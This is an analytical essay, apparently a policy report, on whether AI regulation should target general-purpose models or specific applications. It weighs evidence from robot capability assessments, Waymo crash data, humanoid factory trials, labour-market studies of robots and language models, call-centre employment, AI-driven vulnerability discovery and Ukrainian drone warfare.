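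A model can have broad abilities and still be unreliable, just as a newly qualified doctor has general intelligence and makes plenty of mistakes. Fable 5.2 can write games, plan a business and annotate Auden, and its failures in each do not reduce the number of things people will ask it to do. Someone who wants to regulate only specific applications could argue that these failures make current AI narrow in practice, because companies will use a model only for the few tasks it does dependably. That is a reasonable prediction about careful companies, but the set of dependable tasks is growing too fast to write into a statute.

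Unreliability strengthens one part of the applications position. Only someone who knows how a hospital works can judge whether a 5% error rate is acceptable for summarising notes or disastrous for calculating doses. A medical regulator would have to test the finished product with different memory settings and with typing errors in the input. It would also need a rule for requests outside the tested uses, because a general-purpose model will usually attempt them.

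In combined systems, success rates multiply across components as well as steps. If a camera system, a language model and a robot arm each work 99% of the time and a job needs all three, the job succeeds about 97% of the time. Software can often try again after a failure, but a robot that drops a patient can't undo the fall. Governments that base their rules on combined systems therefore need to know which mistakes a system can undo, whether the model inside it is narrow or general.

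Those who plan around general AI can't take comfort from a high failure rate either. If an attack succeeds with probability q on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

An attack that works only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A criminal who can see which attempt worked doesn't need a reliable model. A safety test should therefore give the model many attempts and a good harness.

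Laws about advanced AI also need to state a success rate. A rule for systems that can work alone for eight hours would cover GPT-6 Astra if the required success rate were 50%, but not if it were 80%.

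## What robots can do and how much general AI they use

Most robots at work today use little or no AI. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million industrial robots in 2025 (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, notes that the large majority of industrial robots follow a script or a person's remote commands. The combined-technology position depends on a much smaller group of robots that sense their surroundings and plan their own movements. Governments could plan for these robots separately from general AI if specialised programs can control them well enough, but will have to plan for both together if the robots become useful only when they run on general-purpose models.

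### Four kinds of control

A scripted robot repeats stored movements. An engineer sets the positions its arm must pass through, and the arm can then weld the same joint on thousands of cars, as long as every car stops in the same place.

A person can control a robot remotely, but delay limits what the robot can do this way. In ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, Ryan Julian, who worked on robot models at DeepMind, explains that a walking robot may have 10 milliseconds to decide where to put its foot, which is too little time to consult a distant computer. He thinks outside help becomes practical when the robot has about a second to decide. He therefore believes, though he has no inside knowledge, that Waymo's support staff give general directions to stopped driverless cars rather than steering them. 1X, which is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO, will let owners schedule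 a remote expert for chores the robot can't manage.

A specialised learned controller is a program trained for one job, such as Amazon's picking model. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, used only simulation to train the network that keeps its robot balanced. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel, with randomly varied conditions. Training on many kinds of simulated floor makes the robot less likely to fall over on a real one.

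One specialised model can also direct many robots. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* introduces DeepFleet, which predicts how the mobile robots in a warehouse will interact and helps assign their tasks and route them around congestion. Amazon reports that DeepFleet made its use of the robots 10% more efficient. Amazon calls it a foundation model, but it covers only warehouse traffic.

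In the simplest way of training a vision-language-action model, people demonstrate a task, such as putting a towel in a basket, and the model learns to predict their movements from the camera images and the instruction:

loss = Σ |a − f(image, instruction)|²

Here a is the movement the demonstrator made at each moment, and f is the movement the model would have made. This resembles predicting the next token of a text, but a large model is too slow to compute every small movement. Figure's *Helix* describes one solution, in which a slow network interprets the scene and the instruction and passes a summary to a fast network, which updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. The Japanese company Telexistence already deploys vision-language-action models, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business.

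### Why movement and touch are harder than text

Mistakes can be harder for a robot to undo than for a language model, which can rewrite a bad sentence. Julian considers this one of the main differences between digital and physical work. A robot that knocks a cup off a table, for example, may have no way to pick it up. Practice is also expensive for robots because their mistakes can break things, while a language model can safely produce a million wrong answers during training.

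Robots also have much less data to learn from, because the internet is full of text but has few recordings of how people's hands move during tasks such as folding a towel. Figure is trying to fill the gap with Index, a collection of recorded human behaviour. The Chinese technology outlet Tencent Technology reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording themselves around the clock.

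Video doesn't show how hard someone is pressing. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric in a garment factory. Too much force distorts the cloth, and with too little the robot can't grip it. Small errors also tend to grow. If the robot's hand drifts slightly off course, it may reach a position that wasn't in any demonstration, and the model then has to extrapolate.

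Moving around is easier for robots than handling objects because it tolerates more error. As Epoch AI points out, a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Simulations also predict movement through open space better than they predict contact between objects.

### Epoch AI's 14 tasks

Videos of robots are a poor guide to their ability, since a company can film many attempts and publish the best one. In its 2026 assessment, Epoch AI instead defined 14 tasks and looked for evidence of how often robots succeed, how fast they are compared with people, what they cost and require, and whether the skill transfers to new objects and places. It considered any type of robot that works without human control.

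The lowest rating is early research, in which robots have shown only parts of the task. The ratings above it are, in order, significant limits in the laboratory, validation in the laboratory, pilots, and full commercial production.

| Task | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Industrial** | | |
| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Production | Amazon's Vulcan arm is close to human speed |
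| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in laboratory | Figure claims 95% accuracy over an hour, at a quarter of a worker's speed |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Robots have used only ports that are easy to reach |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits | Robots can handle some keys and earphones, typically at a third to a fifth of human speed |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person does the screwing |
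| **Household** | | |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in laboratory | One company reports 95% success on T-shirts and 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in laboratory | A robot has worked in unfamiliar homes, but often fails on its first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Different robots do different parts |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | No robot has removed a bag from an indoor bin and closed it |
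| Water plants | Significant limits | One robot pours water on the leaves and the floor |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots cook ingredients that people have already cut up |
| **Navigation** | | |
| Inspect things underwater | Production | Several companies use autonomous submersibles |
| Deliver food | Pilot | Robots serve small zones in a few cities |
| Carry a person through a large building | Pilot | Autonomous wheelchairs take passengers between floors at Narita Airport |

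All three navigation tasks have reached at least the pilot stage, compared with only one of the 11 industrial and household tasks. Amazon's warehouses suit robots because engineers can arrange the building around them. Homes change from day to day, and their owners won't want to retrain a robot when they buy something new, such as a duvet.

Epoch AI considers transfer the main bottleneck. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general models for robots, demonstrated a robot unlocking a door with a key. The robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on that lock. A hotel could not use this robot to open its doors. Lack of transfer matters less in a warehouse, where a machine that can only move boxes can still do useful work all day.

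Epoch AI considers speed less of a problem because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Compared with a person's eight-hour shift, that makes up for being 2.5 times slower, but the robots in the study were typically 3 to 10 times slower, so longer hours would usually close only part of the gap. The argument works better at home, where it usually doesn't matter if the laundry takes all afternoon.

Many of the figures come from the companies themselves, and some are questionable. DYNA Robotics reported that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours at about 60% of human speed, with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. That is about one napkin every 102 seconds, which implies that a person needs about a minute per napkin. This is hard to believe unless the folds were elaborate. DYNA's commercial work provides better evidence. Its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three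 months, and 99% passed the quality check. This was still an easy task, because commercial towels are much alike and someone can refold a bad one.

For warehouse robots such as Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes from containers, Epoch AI relies on interviews with roboticists, who put reliability above 99% and possibly at 99.9%. For underwater robots, it infers a rate well above 99% because customers keep using them. That inference is weak, because customers might keep using a submersible that failed one mission in 20 if it were still cheaper than a team of divers.

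### Robotaxis

Self-driving cars, which are not among the 14 tasks, are the best evidence that a robot can work safely among the public. By September 2026 Waymo offered driverless rides in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 rides in September, about 51,000 a day.

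Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. It reports that its cars had 841 fewer crashes that caused injury, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 such crashes for Waymo's cars, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

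Waymo did this analysis itself, but it has to report its crashes to the federal government, and Quartz (2026) notes that the research behind a slightly earlier version was peer reviewed. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped, so the results are little evidence of how safe they would be on country lanes or snowy mountain passes. Fatal crashes are so rare that 270 million miles is a small sample for measuring them. The difference in ordinary injuries in mapped cities, however, is too large to explain by chance.

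Safety doesn't guarantee a profit. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that, according to California's data, Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger. Taxi drivers also cover some empty miles, but a company with expensive cars needs to limit them.

### Chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

The most informative home test of 2026 came after Epoch AI's assessment. On 17 September, Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a model that controls the robot's whole body. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots had never been in these homes, and Figure did not adjust the model to the homes.

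The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) from the Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿). To pass the living-room test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and even one safety intervention by a person counted as failure. If the living-room trials succeeded at the overall rate, the robot handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time.

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a model that had the same design and the same training on the three chores, but had not first learned from Index. That model succeeded in 9% of trials. The comparison shows that broad training on human behaviour helps a great deal, but not that Index is better than other kinds of broad training, because the weaker model started from random numbers and had no broad training. Figure's earlier model, Helix 02, had started from a vision-language model and would have been a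 stronger baseline. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much task-specific data, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it.

A household would still find 56% frustrating. Epoch AI suggests there would be a large market for a $20,000 robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability. Figure itself says it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

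### A 76-second cycle at Xiaomi

Factories need much higher reliability than homes. In March 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi published results from a humanoid robot on its electric-car assembly line in Beijing. Holm (2026), in *The Humanoid Robot Industry Shipped 16,000 Units in 2025*, reports that the robot installed nuts for three hours without human control. It kept up with the line, which finishes a car every 76 seconds, and had a "dual-side" success rate of 90.2%. If a success required correctly installed nuts on both sides, each side succeeded about 95% of the time.

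An eight-hour shift has 28,800 seconds, and therefore about 379 cycles of 76 seconds.

| Success rate | Expected failures per shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | 37 | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 | 2 hours |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 21 hours |

Holm argues that a robot with a 10% failure rate needs a person to watch it and so doesn't replace a worker. But he assumes that each failure takes two minutes to correct, so 37 failures would take 74 minutes, or about 15% of a shift, and one person could look after several such robots. The more serious problem is that two minutes is longer than a cycle, so about every 13 minutes the factory would have to stop the line or send on a car with a missing nut for someone to fix later.

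The 90.2% figure is also imprecise, because a three-hour run has only about 142 cycles. If the attempts were independent, the robot's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 84% to 94%. To its credit, Xiaomi published a failure rate, which most humanoid makers don't. The result may already be out of date, because The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026) mentioned another Xiaomi factory milestone in November.

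According to Holm, no manufacturer had publicly demonstrated 99% reliability for a humanoid in an uncontrolled production environment. Epoch AI reports that CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims 99% at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. The connectors hang from flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle. If the claim is accurate, the result is more impressive than Xiaomi's, but without a published test it is hard to compare with Xiaomi's three-hour run.

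### AgiBot's six days and other trials

AgiBot, a Shanghai company, ran eight robots around the clock from 23 to 28 June 2026 on a tablet computer production line in Nanchang. They loaded, unloaded and moved parts to within a millimetre. Company executives, who describe the trial in the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), say the robots told good products from faulty ones with a 100% success rate.

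This figure covers the sorting and not necessarily the handling, and the executives don't say how many products the robots sorted or how often a person had to help. The number matters. If a robot makes n attempts without a failure, the highest failure rate f that is still reasonably consistent with the result comes from

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

A hundred perfect attempts are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 perfect attempts. Six days of continuous work could well have produced that many, so AgiBot may have strong unpublished evidence.

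The first workstation reportedly took about four months to set up, and later ones took one to two weeks. RethinkX's argument that machines are cheap to copy depends on savings of this kind. But the later workstations repeated the same job, and one with a different job might take months again.

Other trials have had mixed results. BMW used Figure's robots for ten months in South Carolina, where they moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. The factory had to add safety barriers and improve its wireless network. MERICS's *UBTech*, a commentary from a German institute that studies China, reports that in January 2026 UBTech considered its newest humanoid at most half as efficient as a human worker. The company hopes to reach 80% by 2027.

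### How many humanoids there are

The market research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to China Daily's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Counterpoint Research put the number installed that year at 16,000. Either figure is less than 3% of the roughly 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed that year. Many of the humanoids don't do factory work. AgiBot, which shipped more than 5,100 of them, lists performances, guided tours and collecting training data among their uses.

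Shipments have since grown quickly. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. These sales are weak evidence that humanoids are ready for industry, because a robot that greets visitors can fail every 13 minutes without stopping a production line.

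Company forecasts need similar care. AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, but Counterpoint's market shares imply that it had shipped about 14,000 by the end of September. Unless the company and Counterpoint are counting different machines, AgiBot would have to ship more robots in the last three months of the year than the whole industry did in the previous quarter to reach even the lower figure.

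If trials succeed, the logistics company GXO aims to use up to 1,000 humanoid robots from Apptronik in warehouses over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

### Which robots use general models?

Specialised systems do most of the commercial robot work. Amazon's Vulcan handles only warehouse goods, DeepFleet directs only warehouse traffic, and Waymo's system only drives. Caterpillar and Komatsu have thousands of autonomous trucks in remote mines. This supports RethinkX's claim that robots can be useful without general AI, though in these jobs the environment is controlled or small errors do little harm.

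Epoch AI found that for harder tasks, meaning household chores and complex industrial jobs, every leading company starts with a general model trained on broad data and then adapts it. In 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the Toyota Research Institute found that a broadly trained model did as well as or better than single-task models on nearly every task. Language models went through the same change in the last decade, when adapting a general model became better than training a new one for each purpose.

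Helix 2.5 is more accurately described as a general model of physical behaviour than as general AI. It has learned broadly about how people move, but it didn't start from a language model, and its success at making beds isn't evidence that it could draft a contract. It may still need resources on the scale of general AI, since Figure has committed $3.5 billion of computing power to training Helix.

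There is now good evidence that general models help robots work in new places and handle new objects, but the evidence that they help robots do new tasks is much weaker. Figure's robots had never seen the 30 homes, but they had trained on all three chores elsewhere. When Epoch AI made its assessment, no robot had shown that it could learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations by building on cooking skills it already had.

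General models have reduced the work needed to attempt a new task. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of a set of difficult chores, including using a key, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time. Once a general model becomes reliable enough, it is the more plausible route for the many small jobs that could never justify the years of engineering behind Amazon's stowing robots.

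General models are also entering warehouses. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). HumanoidMegaHub reported in December that a 62-billion-parameter Amazon model was running on 500 robots. Amazon has more than a million robots, so the model was running on fewer than one in 2,000 of them.

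### LeCun's missing household robot

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong basis for machines that act in the physical world. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he said there were no domestic robots, no cars that could drive themselves anywhere, and no machines that could do what a 10-year-old or even a house cat can do. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* notes that his new company, AMI, had raised a reported $1 billion to build an alternative.

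LeCun's explanation is that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody can predict every pixel of the next moment of a video. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world". He wants models to predict an abstract summary of what will happen and ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves.

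LeCun is right that nobody can buy a robot that does housework reliably, and Figure's 56% result two months later did not change that. He goes too far when he calls language models "completely useless" for real sensor data. Telexistence deploys robots whose models combine vision and language, and Physical Intelligence's robots of this kind can fold unfamiliar clothes in unfamiliar homes. AWS also describes robot models that predict what their cameras will see next, and finds that this makes the robots' movements steadier. These predictions can help a robot pick up a cup even when some pixels are wrong.

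Figure's change of method gives LeCun some support, because its best model learned from human behaviour without starting from a vision-language model. But success with different training data doesn't yet show that his own design works. His comparison with a cat is also the wrong standard for a government, because Waymo's cars already carry tens of thousands of Californians a day even though they can't drive everywhere.

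### Robots as coordinated tools

Engineers have mostly combined several tools instead of choosing between one general AI and many narrow programs. Julian suggests that a robot could use an online language model to break "bake a cake" into steps, while onboard computers keep it safe and control how it moves. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help them track their progress, and Helix 02 has separate layers for balance and for controlling the body. The same system can also include a remote operator.

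Coordinating robots does not guarantee success. In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system of several robot arms working together. According to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), the company had stopped using it by February 2026 but kept the underlying technology. Some divisions between tools are disappearing. In the original Helix, one network controlled only the upper body, but in Helix 02 it controls the whole robot, down to individual fingers.

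A combined robot's planning can be much more general than its movements. GPT-6 Astra could presumably explain how to make spaghetti carbonara, but when Epoch AI made its assessment, no general-purpose robot had cooked pasta. Better language models alone will not remove that limit. But once a robot has learned to chop, stir and pour, a general planner could combine those skills into meals that nobody had trained it to cook. The number of jobs the robot could do might then rise much faster than the number of movements it had learned.

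## Which kinds of AI have disrupted work and war so far

RethinkX claims that disruption does not need general AI. Industrial robots are a natural first test of that claim because they were changing factory work decades before anyone connected a language model to one. Testing the claim means identifying, for each measured change in work or war, whether the machine that caused the change had hardly any AI, ran a specialised program or used a general-purpose model.

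### Industrial robots and American jobs

American companies added about 120,000 robots between 1993 and 2007, or one for every thousand workers. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) estimated how this affected employment and wages. They compared 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. Comparing companies with and without robots would not have been enough, because a factory that automates may take business from its rivals, and workers who lose their jobs spend less in local shops.

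They calculated how exposed each zone was to robots from the industries it already had:

exposure = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

The sum covers 19 industries, and the robot figures are adjusted for each industry's growth. If carmakers added 50 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any, a zone with 10% of its jobs in car making would have an exposure of 5, and a zone with 1% would have 0.5.

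A company might buy robots because it is struggling, which would make robots look more harmful than they are. Acemoglu and Restrepo dealt with this by using the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them, since a slump in Ohio is unlikely to explain why European carmakers were buying robots.

"Robots and Jobs" found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs in a commuting zone by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. The fall in employment amounts to about six jobs per robot, most of them outside the factories, in businesses such as shops and construction firms that depended on local spending.

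The national effect was smaller, because people everywhere benefit from cheaper goods and some share in the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that employment fell by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs, and wages by 0.42%. This estimate is less certain than the local one because it comes from a model that assumes, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts costs by 30%.

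The local result held up under some demanding checks. The zones that later got the most robots had not been doing worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and competition from Chinese imports did not explain the difference. The main weakness is that 38% of the robots were in the car industry. A zone's share of car jobs accounts for two thirds of the variation in exposure to robots, so some other problem affecting car-making zones could distort the result. Robots in other industries seemed to have similar effects, but those estimates are less precise.

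Other studies agree that robots displace factory workers but disagree about the effect on total employment. Graetz and Michaels (2018), cited by Acemoglu and Restrepo, compared industries in several countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that new service jobs in Germany fully made up for the manufacturing jobs lost. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers that bought robots took on workers, while their competitors shed more. A factory owner can therefore truthfully report that robots created jobs at the factory even when they reduced employment across the industry.

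Most of these robots used little or no AI. That supports RethinkX's argument in one respect, since machines with hardly any intelligence, let alone general intelligence, measurably reduced employment in hundreds of American towns and cities. But it also means the study provides very little evidence about robots with specialised AI, the combination RethinkX has in mind. Nobody knows whether robots that can see and plan will displace people at the same rate as preprogrammed ones.

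The effect is also small, which counts against predictions of radical change. If the national effect stayed proportional, lowering the employed share of the population by 10 percentage points would take 50 more robots per thousand workers, 50 times the increase over those 14 years. Cheaper and more capable robots could spread faster, but evidence from the robots of the 1990s cannot confirm that forecast.

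### Specialised software

When Acemoglu and Restrepo repeated their comparison for investment in information technology, they found that the more exposed zones had, if anything, higher employment and wages. They think the effects differ because robots take over tasks people were doing, while most other equipment makes people more productive. Very little of the software involved was AI, so the result is only a reason not to assume that every specialised program destroys jobs.

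Machine translation is closer to what RethinkX means by narrow AI. Fortune (2026) describes research from about a decade ago on an early AI feature that translated eBay listings and raised international exports by 17.5%. The feature could only translate, and it changed who could trade with whom. The figure covers sales on one website and does not measure the effect on translators.

Many other specialised systems have no comparable figure. YouTube's recommendations and Clearview's face matching reached enormous numbers of people, but those numbers do not show how much the systems affected society. Some specialised software may have changed society more than industrial robots did, but in ways that economists cannot measure by comparing towns.

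### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known evidence on general-purpose models concerns Americans aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much language models could help with their tasks, and tracked employment from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026.

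Among these young workers, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

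Companies were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks more easily than knowledge they pick up on the job, which would hurt beginners most. Data on how people use Claude fit this explanation. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but showed no similar pattern in occupations where users mostly had it help them with their work.

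Brynjolfsson and colleagues are careful to call these facts descriptive, and there are good reasons for their caution:

- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Of the 30 percentage points they have since lost relative to the least exposed, about 13 only reversed that boom.
- Allowing for how many people in an occupation have degrees cuts the estimated decline from 18 points to 9. If a degree mainly indicates the kind of knowledge AI can replace, the larger figure is the better one. If graduates were in trouble for other reasons, the smaller one is.
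- A large national survey shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in the survey, which could be chance, and 13.2 points in the payroll data.

It is also hard to tell which kind of AI was responsible. The economists repeated their analysis with other rankings of exposed jobs, including one from 2018 based on how well tasks suited the machine learning of the time, and got similar results. Evidently, much the same jobs are exposed to older, specialised AI as to language models. Only the timing and the data on Claude point to general-purpose models.

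Government records support the American finding. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used Census Bureau data that match workers to employers and divided the economy into groups by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Interest rates had risen sharply in 2022, and Tucker estimates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

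### France, Canada and Norway

French companies also hire fewer young people for exposed jobs, according to Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29, comparing March 2026 with November 2022:

| | Most exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| New permanent contracts | −28% | −7.5% |
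| Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

The second row changes how the first should be interpreted. If fewer people leave their jobs, employers have fewer vacancies to fill, so hiring can drop steeply while the number of employees hardly changes. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between companies that use AI intensively and others. AI could still be why people are staying in their jobs, for example if it makes them doubt they would find another. The drop in hiring hurts young people looking for a first job whatever its cause, but it is not yet evidence that AI has reduced the number of jobs in France.

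CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada does not think AI is necessarily the reason young people are finding it harder to get work. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). That suggests a broader cause, such as a weak economy, but does not rule out a smaller contribution from AI. In France, hiring also fell in the least exposed jobs, but the difference between more and less exposed jobs was the more interesting result.

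The clearest reason for doubt comes from Norway. Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found only small, statistically insignificant declines for young workers there. When they repeated the analysis with a false, earlier start date for generative AI, the effects for most age groups were larger than with the real date. The method is therefore probably picking up, at least in part, a trend that began before generative AI.

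The findings from different countries could all be correct, since companies may have adopted AI at different speeds and Norwegian employers may respond differently from American ones. The American evidence is worth taking seriously because two separate sets of records show the same pattern. It is weaker than the evidence on robots, though, because Acemoglu and Restrepo could show that areas exposed to robots were not already following a different trend. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) sensibly concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and adoption by companies is still modest.

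### Call centres

Language models seem well suited to answering customers' questions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, reports that the number of call-centre workers is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, with the steepest fall in the most recent one, but in none of the 62 quarters before that, going back to 2009.

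Call centres had kept hiring for years while companies used narrower automation, such as recorded menus and scripted chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment rose and fell with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or declined while other office work kept growing. This makes a general economic slowdown an unlikely explanation, but others remain possible, such as customers switching to websites. Revelio writes only that the decline "coincided" with the rise of AI chatbots.

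The workers affected have done poorly. Of those who moved to another job in these countries, only 10.8% went into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7–13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

By contrast, the Philippines' outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That total includes information technology and other business services as well as call centres, so it can grow even if call-centre employment falls. Work may also be moving from rich countries, where Revelio found that the decline began, to cheaper ones. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI may be making it easier to trade labour across borders, as translation did for goods on eBay.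 If so, AI could shift jobs from American agents to Filipino ones, at least until chatbots can do the work without human agents.

A 5.3% fall in almost three years is small for an occupation so exposed to language models. Call centres are better evidence that general-purpose models can reverse a long trend than that they can quickly eliminate most of an industry's jobs.

### Software flaws

General-purpose models have changed computer security faster than they have changed office work, and without any robots. By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and also credits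 language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

Security researchers already had specialised tools, such as programs that feed software random inputs until it crashes. Those tools found many flaws over the years without producing a jump like this one. A language model can read the code, identify likely mistakes and write tests to check them. It does this with the same broad coding skill that lets it build a game or repair a website. This is therefore the best example so far of a change that seems to need generality, though it does not need AGI.

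More recorded flaws do not necessarily mean more harm, because defenders may find and repair a flaw before criminals notice it. But the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% while the total has doubled, so the number exploited has also doubled, to about 1,400 so far this year. Repairs are also lagging. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to software maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On that count, maintainers had fixed about 4%. The evidence that AI has sped up discovery is strong, but whether attackers or defenders have gained more is still unclear.

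### Drones in Ukraine

Cheap hardware and human pilots transformed the fighting in Ukraine before onboard AI was common. A typical attack drone there is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and costs a few hundred dollars. A pilot steers it into the target using its camera feed. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that small drones accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. They also reported that 60–80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones never reached their targets. An army can afford to lose most of these drones because they are so cheap.

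Many drone attacks fail because the enemy jams the radio link between drone and pilot. With onboard AI, the pilot chooses a target, and a small image-recognition program keeps the drone pointed at it if the link breaks. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2025) reported that this raised the success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

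If each drone succeeds with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones on average for each hit, so the improvement would cut the number from between five and ten to fewer than two. At $500 a drone, a hit would cost about $700 instead of at least $2,500, plus the price of the onboard computers. These success rates are wartime estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, so the true saving could be much smaller.

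Few drones had such a program at the time. Bondar estimated that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly two million drones of all kinds, or half a per cent. Both armies also beat jamming without AI by using drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Long-range drones mostly fly to coordinates entered beforehand. In September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys in a single night, according to Ukraine's air force.

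The share of drones with onboard AI has probably grown a lot since 2024, so onboard AI may now matter much more. Even so, following a tank on a video feed is a narrow task that a small model on a cheap chip can do. War is the strongest support for the combined-technology position, because ordinary parts together had an enormous effect. But most of these drones relied on a person to understand the battlefield, so a law aimed only at weapons that choose their own targets would not have covered them.

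### How strong the evidence is

RethinkX is right that disruption does not require general AI, since none of the cases here required AGI. However, the clearest examples from factories and Ukraine needed little AI of any kind, and the biggest recent changes in office work and computer security seem to involve general-purpose models.

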